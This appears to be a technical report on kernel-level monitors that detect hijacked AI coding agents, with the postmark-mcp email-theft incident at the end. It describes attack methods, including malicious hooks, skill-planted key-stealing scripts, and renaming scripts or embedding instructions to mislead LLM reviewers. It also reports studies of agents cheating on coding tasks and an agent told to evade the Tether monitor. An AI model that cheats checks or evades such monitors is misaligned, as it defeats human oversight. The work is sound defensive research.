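| AgentSight | 0.4% to 4.9%, average 2.9% | Three developer tasks, three runs each with and without the monitor |
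| AgentLoupe | 4.5% to 8.0%, average 6.7% | Three developer tasks, five runs each with and without the monitor |
| Agent-Warden | 0.2% to 3.5% | An artificial workload of repeated process and file operations, 90 rounds |
| AgentSpy | No significant difference | 12 comparisons, ten runs each with and without the monitor |
| Anand's recorder | Under 1% of processor time | No test details given |
| Tether | No figure | Its developers say `strace` significantly slowed their experiments |

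Bao and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of AgentSight and AgentLoupe because they ran both on the same computer and tasks. AgentSight's overhead again averaged 2.9%. AgentLoupe was about as fast as AgentSight with label-passing turned off, so most of its additional overhead comes from the labels. That overhead was greatest when compiling software, which took 23.0 seconds without a monitor, about the same with label-passing off, and 24.8 seconds with the full system. A large test suite that opens many files may be closer to this task than to one in which the agent mostly waits for the model.

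The AgentSpy result of "no significant difference" does not rule out a slowdown, because run times varied widely. Bühler and colleagues made nine comparisons using the audit system, laurel and Zeek, and three using Falco. In eight of the twelve, the median run was faster with monitoring. The monitor cannot have sped up the agent, so these differences must come from variation between runs. The standard deviation ranged from 7% to 85% of the median. In one of the Falco comparisons, the median rose from 107 seconds to 141, and even this 32% increase was not statistically significant.

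With ten runs on each side, the tests could reliably detect only large effects. Bühler and colleagues calculate that they would have needed between 30 and 18,200 runs per side to detect differences of the size they observed. Their data therefore can't show whether the monitor adds no delay or slows the agent by a few percent. A developer probably wouldn't notice a delay that small among the ordinary differences between runs.

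An operator can measure the monitor's overhead more precisely by running a fixed workload, such as the project's test suite, without the model and timing it with the monitor on and off. Leaving the model out removes variation in its approach to the task and its response time. The test should use the same recording rules as the deployment, because recording every file access adds more overhead than recording only new programs and network connections.

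## Deciding when recorded behaviour does not fit the call

Developers' tools start `curl`, read keys and contact hosts every day, so none of the events recorded in the hijacked `pytest` run is wrong in itself. To decide whether the events are suspicious, an operator can compare them with a list of forbidden actions, with what the declared call should need, or with earlier runs of the same task. The operator can also ask a second language model to judge the record.

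### Fixed prohibitions

The simplest comparison ignores the call. Bühler and colleagues gave AgentSpy four classes of rules, each describing something an agent should never do:

| Rule class | Example of a violation | Hijacked `pytest` run |
|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Opening a file in a `.ssh` folder that is not a public key | Alert: `curl` opens the private key |
| Changes outside the workspace | Deleting a file outside the agent's working folder | No alert |
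| Untrusted programs and privilege gain | Running a program from an untrusted location | Alert only if `check.sh` is in such a location |
| Unlisted hosts | Connecting to a host that is not on the task's allow list | Alert: `curl` contacts the outside host |

Each rule tests a single system call, so one matching event can trigger an alert. The alert includes the rule's name and details such as the process's command line and working directory.

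Their worked example is the key-uploading script described earlier, which an attacker has added to a citation-checking skill. An extra line in the skill's instructions tells the agent to run the script before it reports, supposedly to refresh a metadata cache. The script uploads the keys and then runs the genuine citation check, so the trajectory shows one successful command. The monitor raises two alerts, one for opening the private key and one for contacting an unlisted host.

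The rules don't refer to the declared call, so the monitor can apply them without working out which call an event belongs to. This helps with a hook, whose process starts outside the tool's part of the process tree. Bühler and colleagues assumed an honest harness and did not test this case, but the same rules would apply to any process the monitor records. In their tests with malicious skills, the rules caught 14 of the 18 attacks that ran, with no false alarms.

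A prohibition works well only if clean runs almost never break it. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) studied attacks on the files in which an agent keeps its memory, instructions and settings. Its Falco rules flagged 21 of 60 clean runs, and in all 21 the agent had legitimately updated one of those files. AgentSpy's security rules also run on Falco, so the recorder does not explain the difference in false alarms. The rules prohibit different things, and agents have to update their memory but rarely need a login key during a test run.

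Some tasks do need one, such as pushing code to a server over SSH, a protocol for secure remote login. Bühler and colleagues extend the allow list for such tasks, but every exception also permits more actions that an attacker could use.

The rule on private keys also misses attacks through key agents, the background programs many developers use to hold unlocked keys and use them on request. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) points out that a program can reach the key agent through its socket without reading any file. An attacker could then log in to other machines as the developer, although the key would normally stay in the key agent. A separate rule on connections to that socket would cover this.

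### What the declared call should need

A stricter method starts from the call. Write *P*(*c*) for the programs, files and hosts that call *c* may use, and *O* for those the monitor observed. The excess is everything in *O* that is not in *P*(*c*):

excess = *O* \ *P*(*c*)

For `pytest`, the comparison might look like this:

| | Permitted for `pytest` | Also observed in the hijacked run (the excess) |
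|---|---|---|
| Programs | `bash`, the project's Python, programs the tests normally launch | `sh` running `check.sh`, and `curl` |
| Files read | The project, Python's libraries, system libraries | `check.sh` and the private key |
| Files written | Test caches and temporary files | None |
| Hosts | None | One outside host |

This catches behaviour that a general prohibition would allow. For example, `curl` is an ordinary program in a trusted location, but these tests do not need it.

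The operator should also check for expected events that are missing. An attacker could replace `pytest` with a program that only prints a passing report. That program might use nothing outside the permitted list, so a check for unpermitted behaviour could find nothing. A rule requiring the project's own copy of `pytest` to start would reveal the replacement.

Writing the list is the harder problem. *Aletheia* (2026) describes two established approaches: "sandbox mining", which infers permissions from what a program accessed in observed runs, and static analysis, which derives them from code. For `pytest`, an operator could record several runs on a clean machine and combine the results. But if the malicious hook was already installed, `curl` and the key would end up on the list.

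An operator might be able to find such entries with *Aletheia*'s method, which removes one permission at a time and checks whether the agent can still complete the task. The tests would still pass without access to the private key, so the operator could remove that entry from the list. The method was designed for permissions that a repository's instructions request, so using it on mined lists would be new.

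For MCP servers, *AgentBound* (2025) automatically generates a manifest of permissions and enforces it while the server runs. Its dataset contains 296 popular servers, and 96 of the generated manifests went to the servers' developers for review. A manifest for a whole server has to cover everything the server might legitimately do, so it is usually broader than any single call requires. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a narrower design that computes an allowlist for each call from the agent's identity, the origin of the inputs and the tool's manifest, then loads the list into the kernel before the tool's processes start.

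A list that covers only the tool's processes would miss the hook in the `pytest` example, because the harness starts `check.sh` itself. The operator therefore needs another list for the harness, covering the model provider's address, the transcript folder and any approved hooks.

The list should also come from the model's original call. If a hook rewrites `pytest` as an upload command and the monitor derives its list from the rewritten version, the list will permit the upload. A forged call from a compromised gateway causes the same problem.

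Expectations can also come from the model. Bobadilla, Cesarano and colleagues (2026), in *EPISTEME*, built a harness that runs a shell command only if the model states a reason and picks one of seven types, such as `verify` or `change-state`. The harness compares the workspace before and after the command, and records a contradiction if a command declared as read-only changed a file.

They tested this on coding tasks that an agent could pass only by cheating. Of the 49 runs with cheating, the comparison found a contradiction in 3, while the models disclosed the cheating in their stated reasons in 44. The comparison found so few partly because agents mostly edited code with dedicated file tools, for which the harness itself assigned the type. Neither the stated reasons nor the comparison would reveal the `pytest` theft, because the model doesn't know about it and it changes no file in the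 workspace.

Extra activity can also have an innocent cause. Bühler and colleagues examined 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed their tests. In 16 of them, at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, and in 8 the agent used the network in ways the task did not require. Software faults are another cause. Yang and colleagues cite a study in which 25.0% of 3,864 bug reports about three coding agents involved problems with command execution. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026) treats a deviation from policy as a finding that does not by itself establish an attack or anyone's intent.

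### Earlier runs of the same task

If nobody can say in advance what a task needs, earlier runs can serve as the standard. Bühler and colleagues reduce each run to its commands, file accesses and hosts, and count how often each one occurs. They then convert the counts into proportions within each of the three types. If *p*ₐ(*r*) is resource *r*'s proportion in run *a*, the similarity of runs *a* and *b* for type *T* is

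sim_T(*a*, *b*) = Σ min(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*_b(*r*)) / Σ max(*p*ₐ(*r*), *p*_b(*r*)),

where both sums cover every resource of that type in either run. The result is 1 if the proportions are identical and 0 if the runs share nothing. The overall similarity is the average over the three types.

In the `pytest` example, the clean run starts `bash` and Python once each, so each has a proportion of 1/2. The hijacked run also starts `sh` and `curl`, so all four have a proportion of 1/4. The similarity for commands is

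(1/4 + 1/4 + 0 + 0) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 1/3.

Suppose the clean run reads 40 files once each and the hijacked run reads the same files plus the private key (ignoring the few other files the hook opens). The file similarity is 40/42, or about 0.95. The host similarity is 0 because only the hijacked run contacts a host. The average of the three similarities is about 0.43.

Honest runs of the same task can also have low similarity. In one of AgentSpy's examples, an agent checked the same bibliography three times and passed every test each time. In the third run, it tried web searches for the first time, and its command similarity to each of the other runs fell to 0.36, almost as low as the 0.33 for the hijacked `pytest` run. Across 77 tasks run with one model, repeated runs of the same task had an average similarity of only 0.60.

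A hijack is harder to detect in a long session. If a clean run contains *n* events of one type and the hijacked run adds *k* events involving new resources, the similarity is *n*/(*n* + 2*k*). Starting two new programs gives the 1/3 above when the clean run has 2 program starts, but 0.96 when it has 100, which is well above the usual similarity between honest runs. The measure also ignores totals, so if a project contacts only one host, an extra upload to that host leaves the similarity for hosts at 1.

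Bühler and colleagues designed the measure to study how consistently agents work, not to detect attacks. It works fairly well for that purpose, with sets of runs of one task scoring as more similar than sets that included a very different task in 92.2% of comparisons. A hijacked run is much harder to detect because it still does the original task.

Chen and colleagues tested a detector that learned which sequences of six system calls occurred in 176 clean runs, then flagged any run with a new sequence. It flagged all 55 attacks, but also 58 of the 60 clean runs set aside for testing. A simple decision tree that used features such as the size and timing of file changes flagged only 3 of those 60 clean runs. However, it could assess only 23 of the 55 attacks, and it flagged 15 of them.

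Earlier runs are more useful to an operator who compares individual calls instead of whole tasks. An agent may solve a task in many ways, but `pytest` on the same project should behave much the same each time. Checking each new program, file or host separately also prevents 40 ordinary file reads from hiding one stolen key. New tests and updated libraries will still produce unfamiliar events. Earlier runs are also a safe standard only if nobody had hijacked them.

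### A second language model as reviewer

A language model can consider the purpose of an action, which fixed rules handle poorly. Given the instruction "push this branch" and a record of `ssh` reading a key, it can recognise that reading the key fits the instruction. *AgentSight* prompts its second model to act as a security analyst and return an explanation with a confidence score. This approach can reveal attacks that nobody has written a rule for, but the score is the model's own estimate, not a measured probability.

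The cost depends on how often the reviewer reads the record. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) counts the tokens (the units of text for which providers charge) that a monitor reads and writes, each multiplied by its price. Suppose a session has 100 messages of 500 tokens each. Reading each message once takes 50,000 tokens. Rereading everything so far after each new message takes

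500 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 2,525,000 tokens,

about 50 times as many. In practice the difference is usually smaller, because a monitor does not have to reach a decision after every message.

*MCAIR* (2026) measured the tokens and time needed for a single review after a run had ended. GPT-4o mini used about 4,960 tokens on average when it read the full trajectory, compared with about 1,160 when it read only the final answer. Calls to the reviewing models took about one to three seconds on average. Reviewing a raw system-call record could take far more tokens, which is one reason to merge events first, as AgentSight does.

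Operators can avoid most of the delay from model review by letting fixed checks settle the easy cases. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) proposes combining rules on traces with model audits for this reason. In *Agent-Sentry* (2026), a model call took 1.2 seconds, and reviewing every decision added 2.4 seconds to an average run. The full system consulted the model on only 3.1% of decisions, which cut the average added delay to 0.073 seconds. The risk is that the model never examines a hijack that the earlier checks have cleared.

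An attacker can also write text for the reviewer to read. Bühler and colleagues warn that adversarial text in a tool's output can mislead a model that judges the trajectory. A system-call record contains less free text, but the attacker still chooses some of it, including script names, command arguments and host names. Renaming `check.sh` to `upload_test_coverage.sh` might make the theft look like routine reporting, and a long argument could contain instructions for the reviewer.

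The operator can limit the damage by not letting the model dismiss alerts from fixed rules. The model can still rank and explain alerts and raise new ones. If `curl` has opened a private key during a test run, a person should see the alert even if the script's name sounds harmless.

### Alerting, killing the process or blocking the call

*ToolGuardian* (2026) compares a tool's description with its observed effects and records any discrepancy as a fact. A separate policy then determines the response, which may be to reject or restrict the tool, issue a warning or block the tool at runtime.

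*ActPlane* (2026) describes a system that builds three responses into the kernel. `notify` lets the action happen and sends a message. `kill` ends the process after the action. `block` refuses the system call before it takes effect, so there is no gap between the check and the action.

Like AgentLoupe, ActPlane uses labels that spread between processes, files and network connections. In the `pytest` example, an operator could label the files in the `.ssh` folder and block outside connections from any process that has read them. `curl` could still open the key, but the kernel would refuse its connection. If the rule covered the harness's whole process tree, it would apply to the hook as well as the tests. It would also stop a legitimate push over SSH unless the operator made an exception for that server.

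An operator can rely on ActPlane's `block` to stop an action before it happens only if `bpf` is on the kernel's list of active security modules. The software documentation includes a check for this.

#### The evidence for enforcing rules in the kernel

ActPlane identifies 1,361 policies for agents, such as "run tests before committing", among 2,116 statements from 64 software repositories. It classes 83% of these policies as observable in the system. That figure includes the 38% of policies that depend on the contents of a file, which ordinary code checkers handle better. The operating system could enforce the other 607 observable policies, about 45% of the total. Many of these are rules about good working practice, so the figure is weak evidence of how often attacks require kernel enforcement.

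To compare ActPlane with checks on tool calls, the researchers sampled 38 of the 607 policies. For each policy, an agent wrote two action sequences that complied and three that broke the rule, giving 114 violations in total. In each set of three, one violation was a direct tool call, one used a script, and one was hidden in another file behind a harmless-looking command. The tool-call checks were a language model, a set of text patterns and a system that tracks data between tools. They each detected 34% to 40% of the violations, while ActPlane detected 77.2%.

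Tool-call checks scored low partly because only a third of the violations in the test cases were direct. A system that caught all of those and nothing else would score 33%. The more informative result is that the checks caught almost none of the hidden violations, which resemble an altered test that `pytest` loads. None of the cases involved a malicious hook in the harness.

ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 compliant sequences, compared with 24 to 28 for the tool-call checks. Most of its errors came from rules that a language model had written too broadly. After one round of revision, ActPlane's detection rate rose to 94.7% on the same violations used to correct the rules, so this figure probably overstates its performance on new ones.

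Much of ActPlane's benefit came from telling the agent why an action was wrong. The agent complied after 97.7% of detections when ActPlane gave a reason, compared with 31.4% when it gave only a generic refusal. Explanations would not help against a hijack, because the model did not request the action and cannot correct it. They also reach the model through the harness's hooks, which the attacker may control. An alert about a suspected hijack should therefore go to a person or system outside the harness.

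In another test, on workplace tasks, ActPlane stopped 78 of 106 unsafe actions but also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. A model wrote ActPlane's rules from each task's description. Those descriptions included the request for the unsafe action, so the model could write a rule against it. The description of a hijacked run might be only "run the tests", which would not show the model what to prohibit.

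ActPlane slowed complete workloads by 1.9% to 8.4%, depending on the workload and the number of rules.

#### Choosing a response

An alert may come too late to prevent a theft. In the example, the harness started the tests 0.75 seconds after `curl` started, and the upload had probably finished by then. A model that takes more than a second to respond could not prevent the upload unless the monitor paused the process first. Killing `curl` when it opens the key, before it sends anything, might work. But killing the process would be too late for an action that does its damage in one step, such as deleting a file. To prevent irreversible harm, the operator needs a rule that the kernel can apply immediately.

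Blocking can also make agents fail at ordinary tasks, as *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) found in tests of 12 coding agents. The strictest policy tested limited network access to a fixed list of sites, made most of the filesystem read-only and removed administrator privileges. Even on the 82 tasks that remained solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Of 2,051 runs with complete records, 675 hit at least one restriction, and 500 of those hit a network restriction. If the policy had raised alerts instead of blocking, about a third of these ordinary runs would have produced at least one.

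A block can also be incomplete. Chen and colleagues found that making an agent's memory file read-only stopped direct writes but still let the agent delete or replace the file. Stronger controls stopped all six methods the researchers tried, but also blocked an approved update. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* explains that a sandbox rule applies to a path, not to the file itself. It recommends testing each forbidden path by trying to read it, rename it, move its parent folder and reach it through links.

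The right response also depends on the purpose of the run. When Bühler and colleagues audit a skill in a disposable virtual machine, they let the attack finish, because blocking one step would hide the steps that depend on it. On a developer's own computer, the operator could block test runs from reading private keys or connecting to unlisted hosts, since these tests need neither. An alert is usually better for an unfamiliar program or an unusual file read, because legitimate runs produce many of both.

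## How to test a monitor and read its scores

Before relying on a monitor, an operator should hijack an agent in an isolated environment with fake secrets and check whether the monitor raises an alert. The monitor's recall and false-alarm rate depend heavily on which hijacks and which clean tasks the test includes.

### Designing the test

The tester first needs proof from a source other than the monitor that each hijack ran, because the monitor's alerts can't reveal an attack it missed. In the `pytest` example, the tester could install a harmless hook that reads a decoy key, contacts a server the tester controls and writes a marker file. If the marker appears and the monitor raises no alert, the monitor has missed a hijack. The marker should go in a folder where the agent is allowed to write, or the monitor may flag the marker instead of the theft of the key. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense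 for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in ORBIT, a benchmark for monitors that record system calls. Each attack in ORBIT leaves its own file or network event, and the benchmark scores the attack by looking for that trace.

The next step is a control run, in which the malicious file is present but nothing runs it. For the hook, the tester leaves `check.sh` on the disk and removes the setting that starts it. An alert in this run would mean the monitor is reacting to the file's presence or to the ordinary task. The tester should also try a harmless hook on the same event, such as one that formats code, because otherwise a monitor that flagged every hook would get a perfect score.

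The clean runs should cover the full range of the agent's normal work. Sistla and colleagues found 74 false alarms in their test of Tether, the monitor that traces each command an agent proposes. In 50, the agent had edited a protected file without being asked to, for example while installing a package. Another 17 came from broad searches that opened every file in a folder, including secret ones, and 7 came from contact with hosts the task had not declared. Clean runs limited to unit tests would probably have revealed very few of these.

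A monitor that compares declared and executed commands could pass a test on Linux but raise many false alarms on Windows. Yang and colleagues found accidental changes to commands on Windows. These changes did not occur in any of about 167,000 calls on Linux where the harness passed the command to the shell as an argument.

The agent's model can also affect a monitor's scores. Kashyap and colleagues tested their own monitor, Argus, with the same settings on agents that used four different models. Argus raised no false alarms with GPT-5.1 but flagged 27.9% of the clean scenarios with GLM-5.2. An operator should test a monitor with the model that the agents will use.

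The tester should repeat each run, because an agent may carry out an attack on one attempt and not on the next. Repeating one attack mostly measures how the agent's behavior varies, so the tester needs different attacks to learn more about the monitor.

Finally, recall should count only hijacks that ran. In the HookPry experiment, the hooks fired in about 82% of runs. There was nothing to flag in the other 18%, so a test that counted every run as a hijack would give even a perfect monitor a recall of only about 82%.

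Counting failed attacks as successes for the monitor causes the opposite error. Kashyap and colleagues report a "defense success rate", which includes attacks that the agent refused to carry out. The last column below uses their figures to calculate how far Argus reduced the number of successful attacks:

| Agent's model | Attacks that succeeded without Argus | Attacks that succeeded with Argus | Reported defence success rate | Reduction in successful attacks |
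|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 61.1% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 72.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 63.1% | 35% |

Claude Opus 4.7 has a perfect score mainly because it rarely carried out the attacks in the first place. GLM-5.2 has a slightly higher defence rate than GPT-5.1, although Argus helped it much less. The 60% for GPT-5.1 is approximate because the percentages are consistent with 111 attack scenarios without Argus and 126 with it.

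Testing the recorder separately from the rules also helps. Sistla and colleagues generated sequences of file operations with known results, ran them through randomly chosen programs and system calls, and checked whether Tether reconstructed them correctly. They also instructed an agent to evade the monitor. The agent's success rate fell from 40% to 0% over three versions of Tether as the researchers fixed gaps such as a failure to follow hard links, which give one file several names.

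### AgentSpy's detection experiment

Bühler and colleagues followed most of this design when they tested AgentSpy. They used Skill-Inject, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues with 202 pairs, each made up of an ordinary task and a skill that contains a malicious instruction. Some of these instructions state the harmful action openly, while others tell the agent to run a script that comes with the skill. Bühler and colleagues chose only the script attacks, because the trajectory then shows just the command that starts the script.

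The researchers selected one case from each of five attack types: stealing data, destroying data, disrupting a service, installing malware and creating a backdoor. They ran each case five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it, for 50 runs in total. In the runs without the instruction, any malicious script stayed in the skill's folder. The agent was Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against which Schmotz and colleagues had reported a high attack success rate. The benchmark wrote a particular file whenever the script ran, and the researchers also inspected the runs by hand.

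| Type of run | Runs | Flagged by AgentSpy |
|---|---|---|
| With the instruction; the attack ran | 18 | 14 |
| With the instruction; the attack did not run | 7 | 0 |
| Without the instruction | 25 | 0 |

AgentSpy therefore had a recall of 78% and raised no false alarms in 32 runs. All four misses were runs of the backdoor attack. Its script adds an attacker's address to the project's Git settings as a *remote*, a place where a developer can send code. The settings file is inside the folder where the agent may write, and the script contacts no host, so none of AgentSpy's four rule classes applied. The harm would come later, if the agent sent code to that address. A rule against new remotes would catch the attack but would also flag tasks that need one.

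These attacks resemble an execution-layer hijack through an altered script, because the logged command does not show what the script does. They differ in that the model ran the script because of a planted instruction. The experiment did not include a hook that the harness starts by itself.

### How much 14 out of 18 can show

A small sample leaves a wide range of plausible values for the true recall. One standard way to calculate that range is the Wilson interval. If a monitor flags a proportion *p* of *n* hijacks, the limits of the interval are

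(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 14 of 18, the interval runs from about 55% to 91%. AgentSpy might miss almost half of such attacks, or fewer than one in ten.

Even this range is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the 18 runs are independent, but they are repeats of only five scripts. A fixed rule responds the same way whenever a script makes the same system calls. AgentSpy flagged every completed attack by four of the scripts and none by the fifth, the backdoor script. If the researchers had run the backdoor script another hundred times, the measured recall would have fallen to about 12% (14 of 118) without any change to the monitor. Counting scripts instead of runs gives 4 out of 5, with an interval from 38% to 96%. That calculation still treats the five scripts as a random sample of attacks,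 although the researchers picked them to cover different types.

The absence of false alarms in the 32 clean runs is also weak evidence that the false-alarm rate is low. A monitor with a 9% false-alarm rate would raise none in 32 independent clean runs about 5% of the time, since 0.91³² ≈ 0.05. The runs also covered only five tasks. If a monitor tends to respond the same way to every run of a task, the effective sample size is closer to five, and zero false alarms in five tasks is compatible with a rate as high as 45%.

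### A larger test

Tether's test was much larger. Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which agents do software and system-administration work, sometimes with a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks within its scope and flagged 74 of 1,590 clean runs, or 4.7%.

However, the main test excluded runs that used background processes or databases, as well as attacks that look normal at the level of system calls, such as a malicious change to code in a permitted file. According to the paper, a language model would have to inspect the content of 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other.

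Of the 344 attacks, 199 came from a benchmark with only four harmful side tasks, so the set is also less varied than it looks. Sistla and colleagues refined their rules on traces from the benchmarks until they no longer blocked too much clean work. The scores therefore partly measure how well the rules fit these runs. A sounder test would have kept some tasks aside until the rules were final.

The comparison with another monitor is more informative, because both monitors judged the same runs. The model-based reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode caught 91.6% of the attacks and flagged 9.7% of the clean runs. With Tether's rules, it flagged fewer clean runs (3.5%) but also caught slightly fewer attacks (89.2%). With or without those rules, it did not detect attacks hidden inside scripts. This supports recording what a script does, although the tuning of the rules probably favoured Tether.

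### Precision when hijacks are rare

For a monitor, as for an audit of the log, precision depends on how common hijacks are. If a proportion π of runs is hijacked,

precision = π × recall / (π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate).

Suppose that 1 run in 1,000 is hijacked and the monitor has AgentSpy's measured recall of 78%. In 100,000 runs, it would flag about 78 of the 100 hijacks. The number of false alarms depends on the false-alarm rate:

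| False-alarm rate | False alarms in 100,000 runs | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 9% | 8,991 | 0.9% |
| 5% | 4,995 | 1.5% |
| 1% | 999 | 7% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 44% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 89% |

The 1-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, but the same pattern appears whenever hijacks are rare. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, an operator would investigate about 13 false alarms for each hijack caught. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only from 7% to 9%, so reducing false alarms matters far more. With Tether's false-alarm rate of 4.7%, precision would be about 2% even if it caught every hijack. Sistla and colleagues acknowledge that most blocks in real use would fall on harmless actions.

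AgentSpy had a precision of 100% in its test, but 36% of the test runs contained an attack. If its true false-alarm rate were 9%, its expected precision in that test would still be about 83%, but it would be below 1% if only 1 in 1,000 runs were hijacked. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the share of hijacked runs in the test.

To show with 95% confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 independent clean runs with no false alarms. Operators can collect clean runs more easily than attacks, for example by running the monitor on everyday work for several weeks without letting it block anything. Someone still has to investigate each flag, because it could be a real hijack.

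### What rare attacks and new tools do to detectors

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measured these effects on detectors that read trajectories. The agents were under prompt injection and the detectors did not use system calls, so the results cannot show how well any monitor detects a hijack that leaves the log clean. The base-rate arithmetic also applies to detectors that use system calls, and some of the other problems may too.

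The researchers first reviewed eleven earlier evaluations. In test sets with both normal and abnormal runs, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the runs, and no evaluation varied that share. Six of the eleven reported no test on data from a second source.

They then tested several detectors on two benchmarks, AgentDrift and AgentDojo. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic trajectories from five areas, including banking and coding. They took 2,686 recorded runs from AgentDojo, 2,294 of which contained a successful attack. They set the detectors' alert thresholds without using the test data.

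Researchers often summarise a detector by its *AUROC*, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen clean run. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. On AgentDrift, a simple statistical classifier that used tool names and features such as trajectory length had an AUROC of 0.879. If 2% of runs were attacks, its precision (the share of alerts that are real attacks) would still be only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for every real one. If 1 in 1,000 runs were attacks, its precision would be 0.4%.

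The choice of clean runs also affected precision. AgentDrift includes "hard negatives", which are harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At the 2% attack rate, the classifier's precision was 11.7% when all the clean runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were all hard negatives. Testers should therefore say which kinds of clean runs a false-alarm rate covers.

Detectors can also do worse on new tools. Abbasi and colleagues tested this by hiding the names of some tools, so that the detectors treated them as unfamiliar. A neural network that read the sequence of tool calls had an AUROC of 0.936 when every tool was familiar, but 0.674 when none were, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A simpler classifier that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830, and it outperformed the neural network once about half of the tool calls involved unfamiliar tools.

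The network failed because its training data had never included an unknown tool. When the researchers hid some tool names at random during training, its false-alarm rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, even when every tool was unfamiliar. A monitor trained on earlier system-call records might react just as badly to a new compiler or package manager. Operators can check this by leaving some programs out of the training runs and including them in the test.

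Detectors trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The same methods worked when trained and tested within AgentDojo, and one that read the text of each run reached an AUROC of 0.996. That detector had largely learned the benchmark's wording. Five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in none of the clean runs.

A runtime monitor could pass a test for a similarly shallow reason. For example, if the tester's decoy server is the only unlisted host in the test, a rule against unlisted hosts will look perfect. Adding legitimate tasks that contact other unlisted hosts would give a more realistic result.

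Abbasi and colleagues also tested AlignmentCheck, a released monitor that uses a language model to check whether each action serves the user's request. It was not trained on AgentDojo or AgentDrift. Its AUROC on AgentDojo was 0.930 with Llama 3.3 and 0.934 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, but at a 2% attack rate most of its alerts would be false. Precision would be 9.6% with Llama and 32.0% with Claude on AgentDojo, and 7.3% and 5.4% on AgentDrift. A monitor that scores well on someone else's data still needs to be tested on the operator's own agents.

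### The missing test against malicious hooks

No research paper seems to have tested a behavioural monitor against malicious hooks or tools substituted after the call. The attacks on AgentSpy, Argus and Tether all came through the agent's own actions. Li and colleagues tested only static scanners against HookPry's plugins and list dynamic analysis among the defences they did not evaluate.

HookPry would be a good basis for such a test because it independently checks whether each of its 40 attacks had the intended effect. A tester could start a kernel recorder before the harness, run the cases, and use the same plugins without their hook settings as controls. Adding harmless hooks on the same events would show whether the monitor could distinguish attacks from ordinary automation.

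Forty distinct hooks would provide much better evidence than repeated runs of five scripts. Even if the monitor flagged all 40, its true recall on similar hooks could be as low as about 93%. The result would apply only to hooks that start shell commands, the type HookPry uses. If a harness can also run hooks inside its own process, those hooks would need separate test cases.

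## What runtime monitoring misses

A monitor that caught every hook in HookPry could still miss a malicious tool that starts no new program and makes the same system calls as a benign one.

### Harm inside a running tool

In September 2025, somebody published an npm package called `postmark-mcp`, which let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service. According to Koi, the security company that disclosed the attack, the publisher had copied the code of Postmark's own MCP server. The early versions worked as expected, but version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every message to an outside address. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) records the same version and method. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published its server on npm before the incident.

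Users of Postmark's original server gave it a recipient, a subject and a body, Postmark explains. The copy presumably took the same arguments, so the declared call would have looked normal. The agent then saw a successful send. A monitor on the developer's computer could have caught the theft only if it recorded the right thing:

| Record | Entry when the agent sent a message | Sign of the theft |
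|---|---|---|
| Shell commands and new programs | Nothing, because the MCP server was already running | None |
| Hosts contacted | A connection to Postmark, as for any message | None |
| Message content | A message with one more recipient than the declared call | The extra recipient |
| Postmark's delivery log | A delivery to the outside address | The extra delivery |

The entry for hosts is an inference. Koi reports that the attacker added only the BCC line to Postmark's code, and Spectra Assure's *postmark-mcp*, a page of scan results, shows that the package was described as using Postmark's official software library. The stolen copy therefore probably left the computer as part of the ordinary request to Postmark, whose servers then delivered it to the attacker.

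To catch the theft as it happened, a monitor would have had to read each message before encryption and compute

extra recipients = recipients in the message \ recipients in the declared call.

An operator could check outgoing messages for added recipients with a decrypting proxy, or with probes like those AgentSight uses on model traffic. But the monitor has to parse each tool's message format, and companies that deliberately copy all mail to an archive would need an exception. The check would also miss a tool that changed a message's wording without adding a recipient.

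Searching the delivery log is easier, and Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* and Koi both recommend it. The attacker does not control that log, but searching it reveals the theft only after the mail has gone. Pinning the package to an earlier version would have prevented the theft.

Nobody has established how many people the attack affected. Koi's estimate of about 300 organisations assumes 1,500 downloads a week, with a fifth of them in active use. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total. It also dates the first upload to 15 September and the malicious version to 17 September, which is hard to reconcile with Koi's account that the tool had become part of developers' daily work.

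The 1,643 downloads of `postmark-mcp` may represent few real users, because automated systems download every new npm version, as Tenable's *Download pumping* explains. When Tenable published a test package and changed only its version number, each version drew about 136 downloads. At that rate, sixteen versions would draw about 2,200 downloads, more than `postmark-mcp` did.

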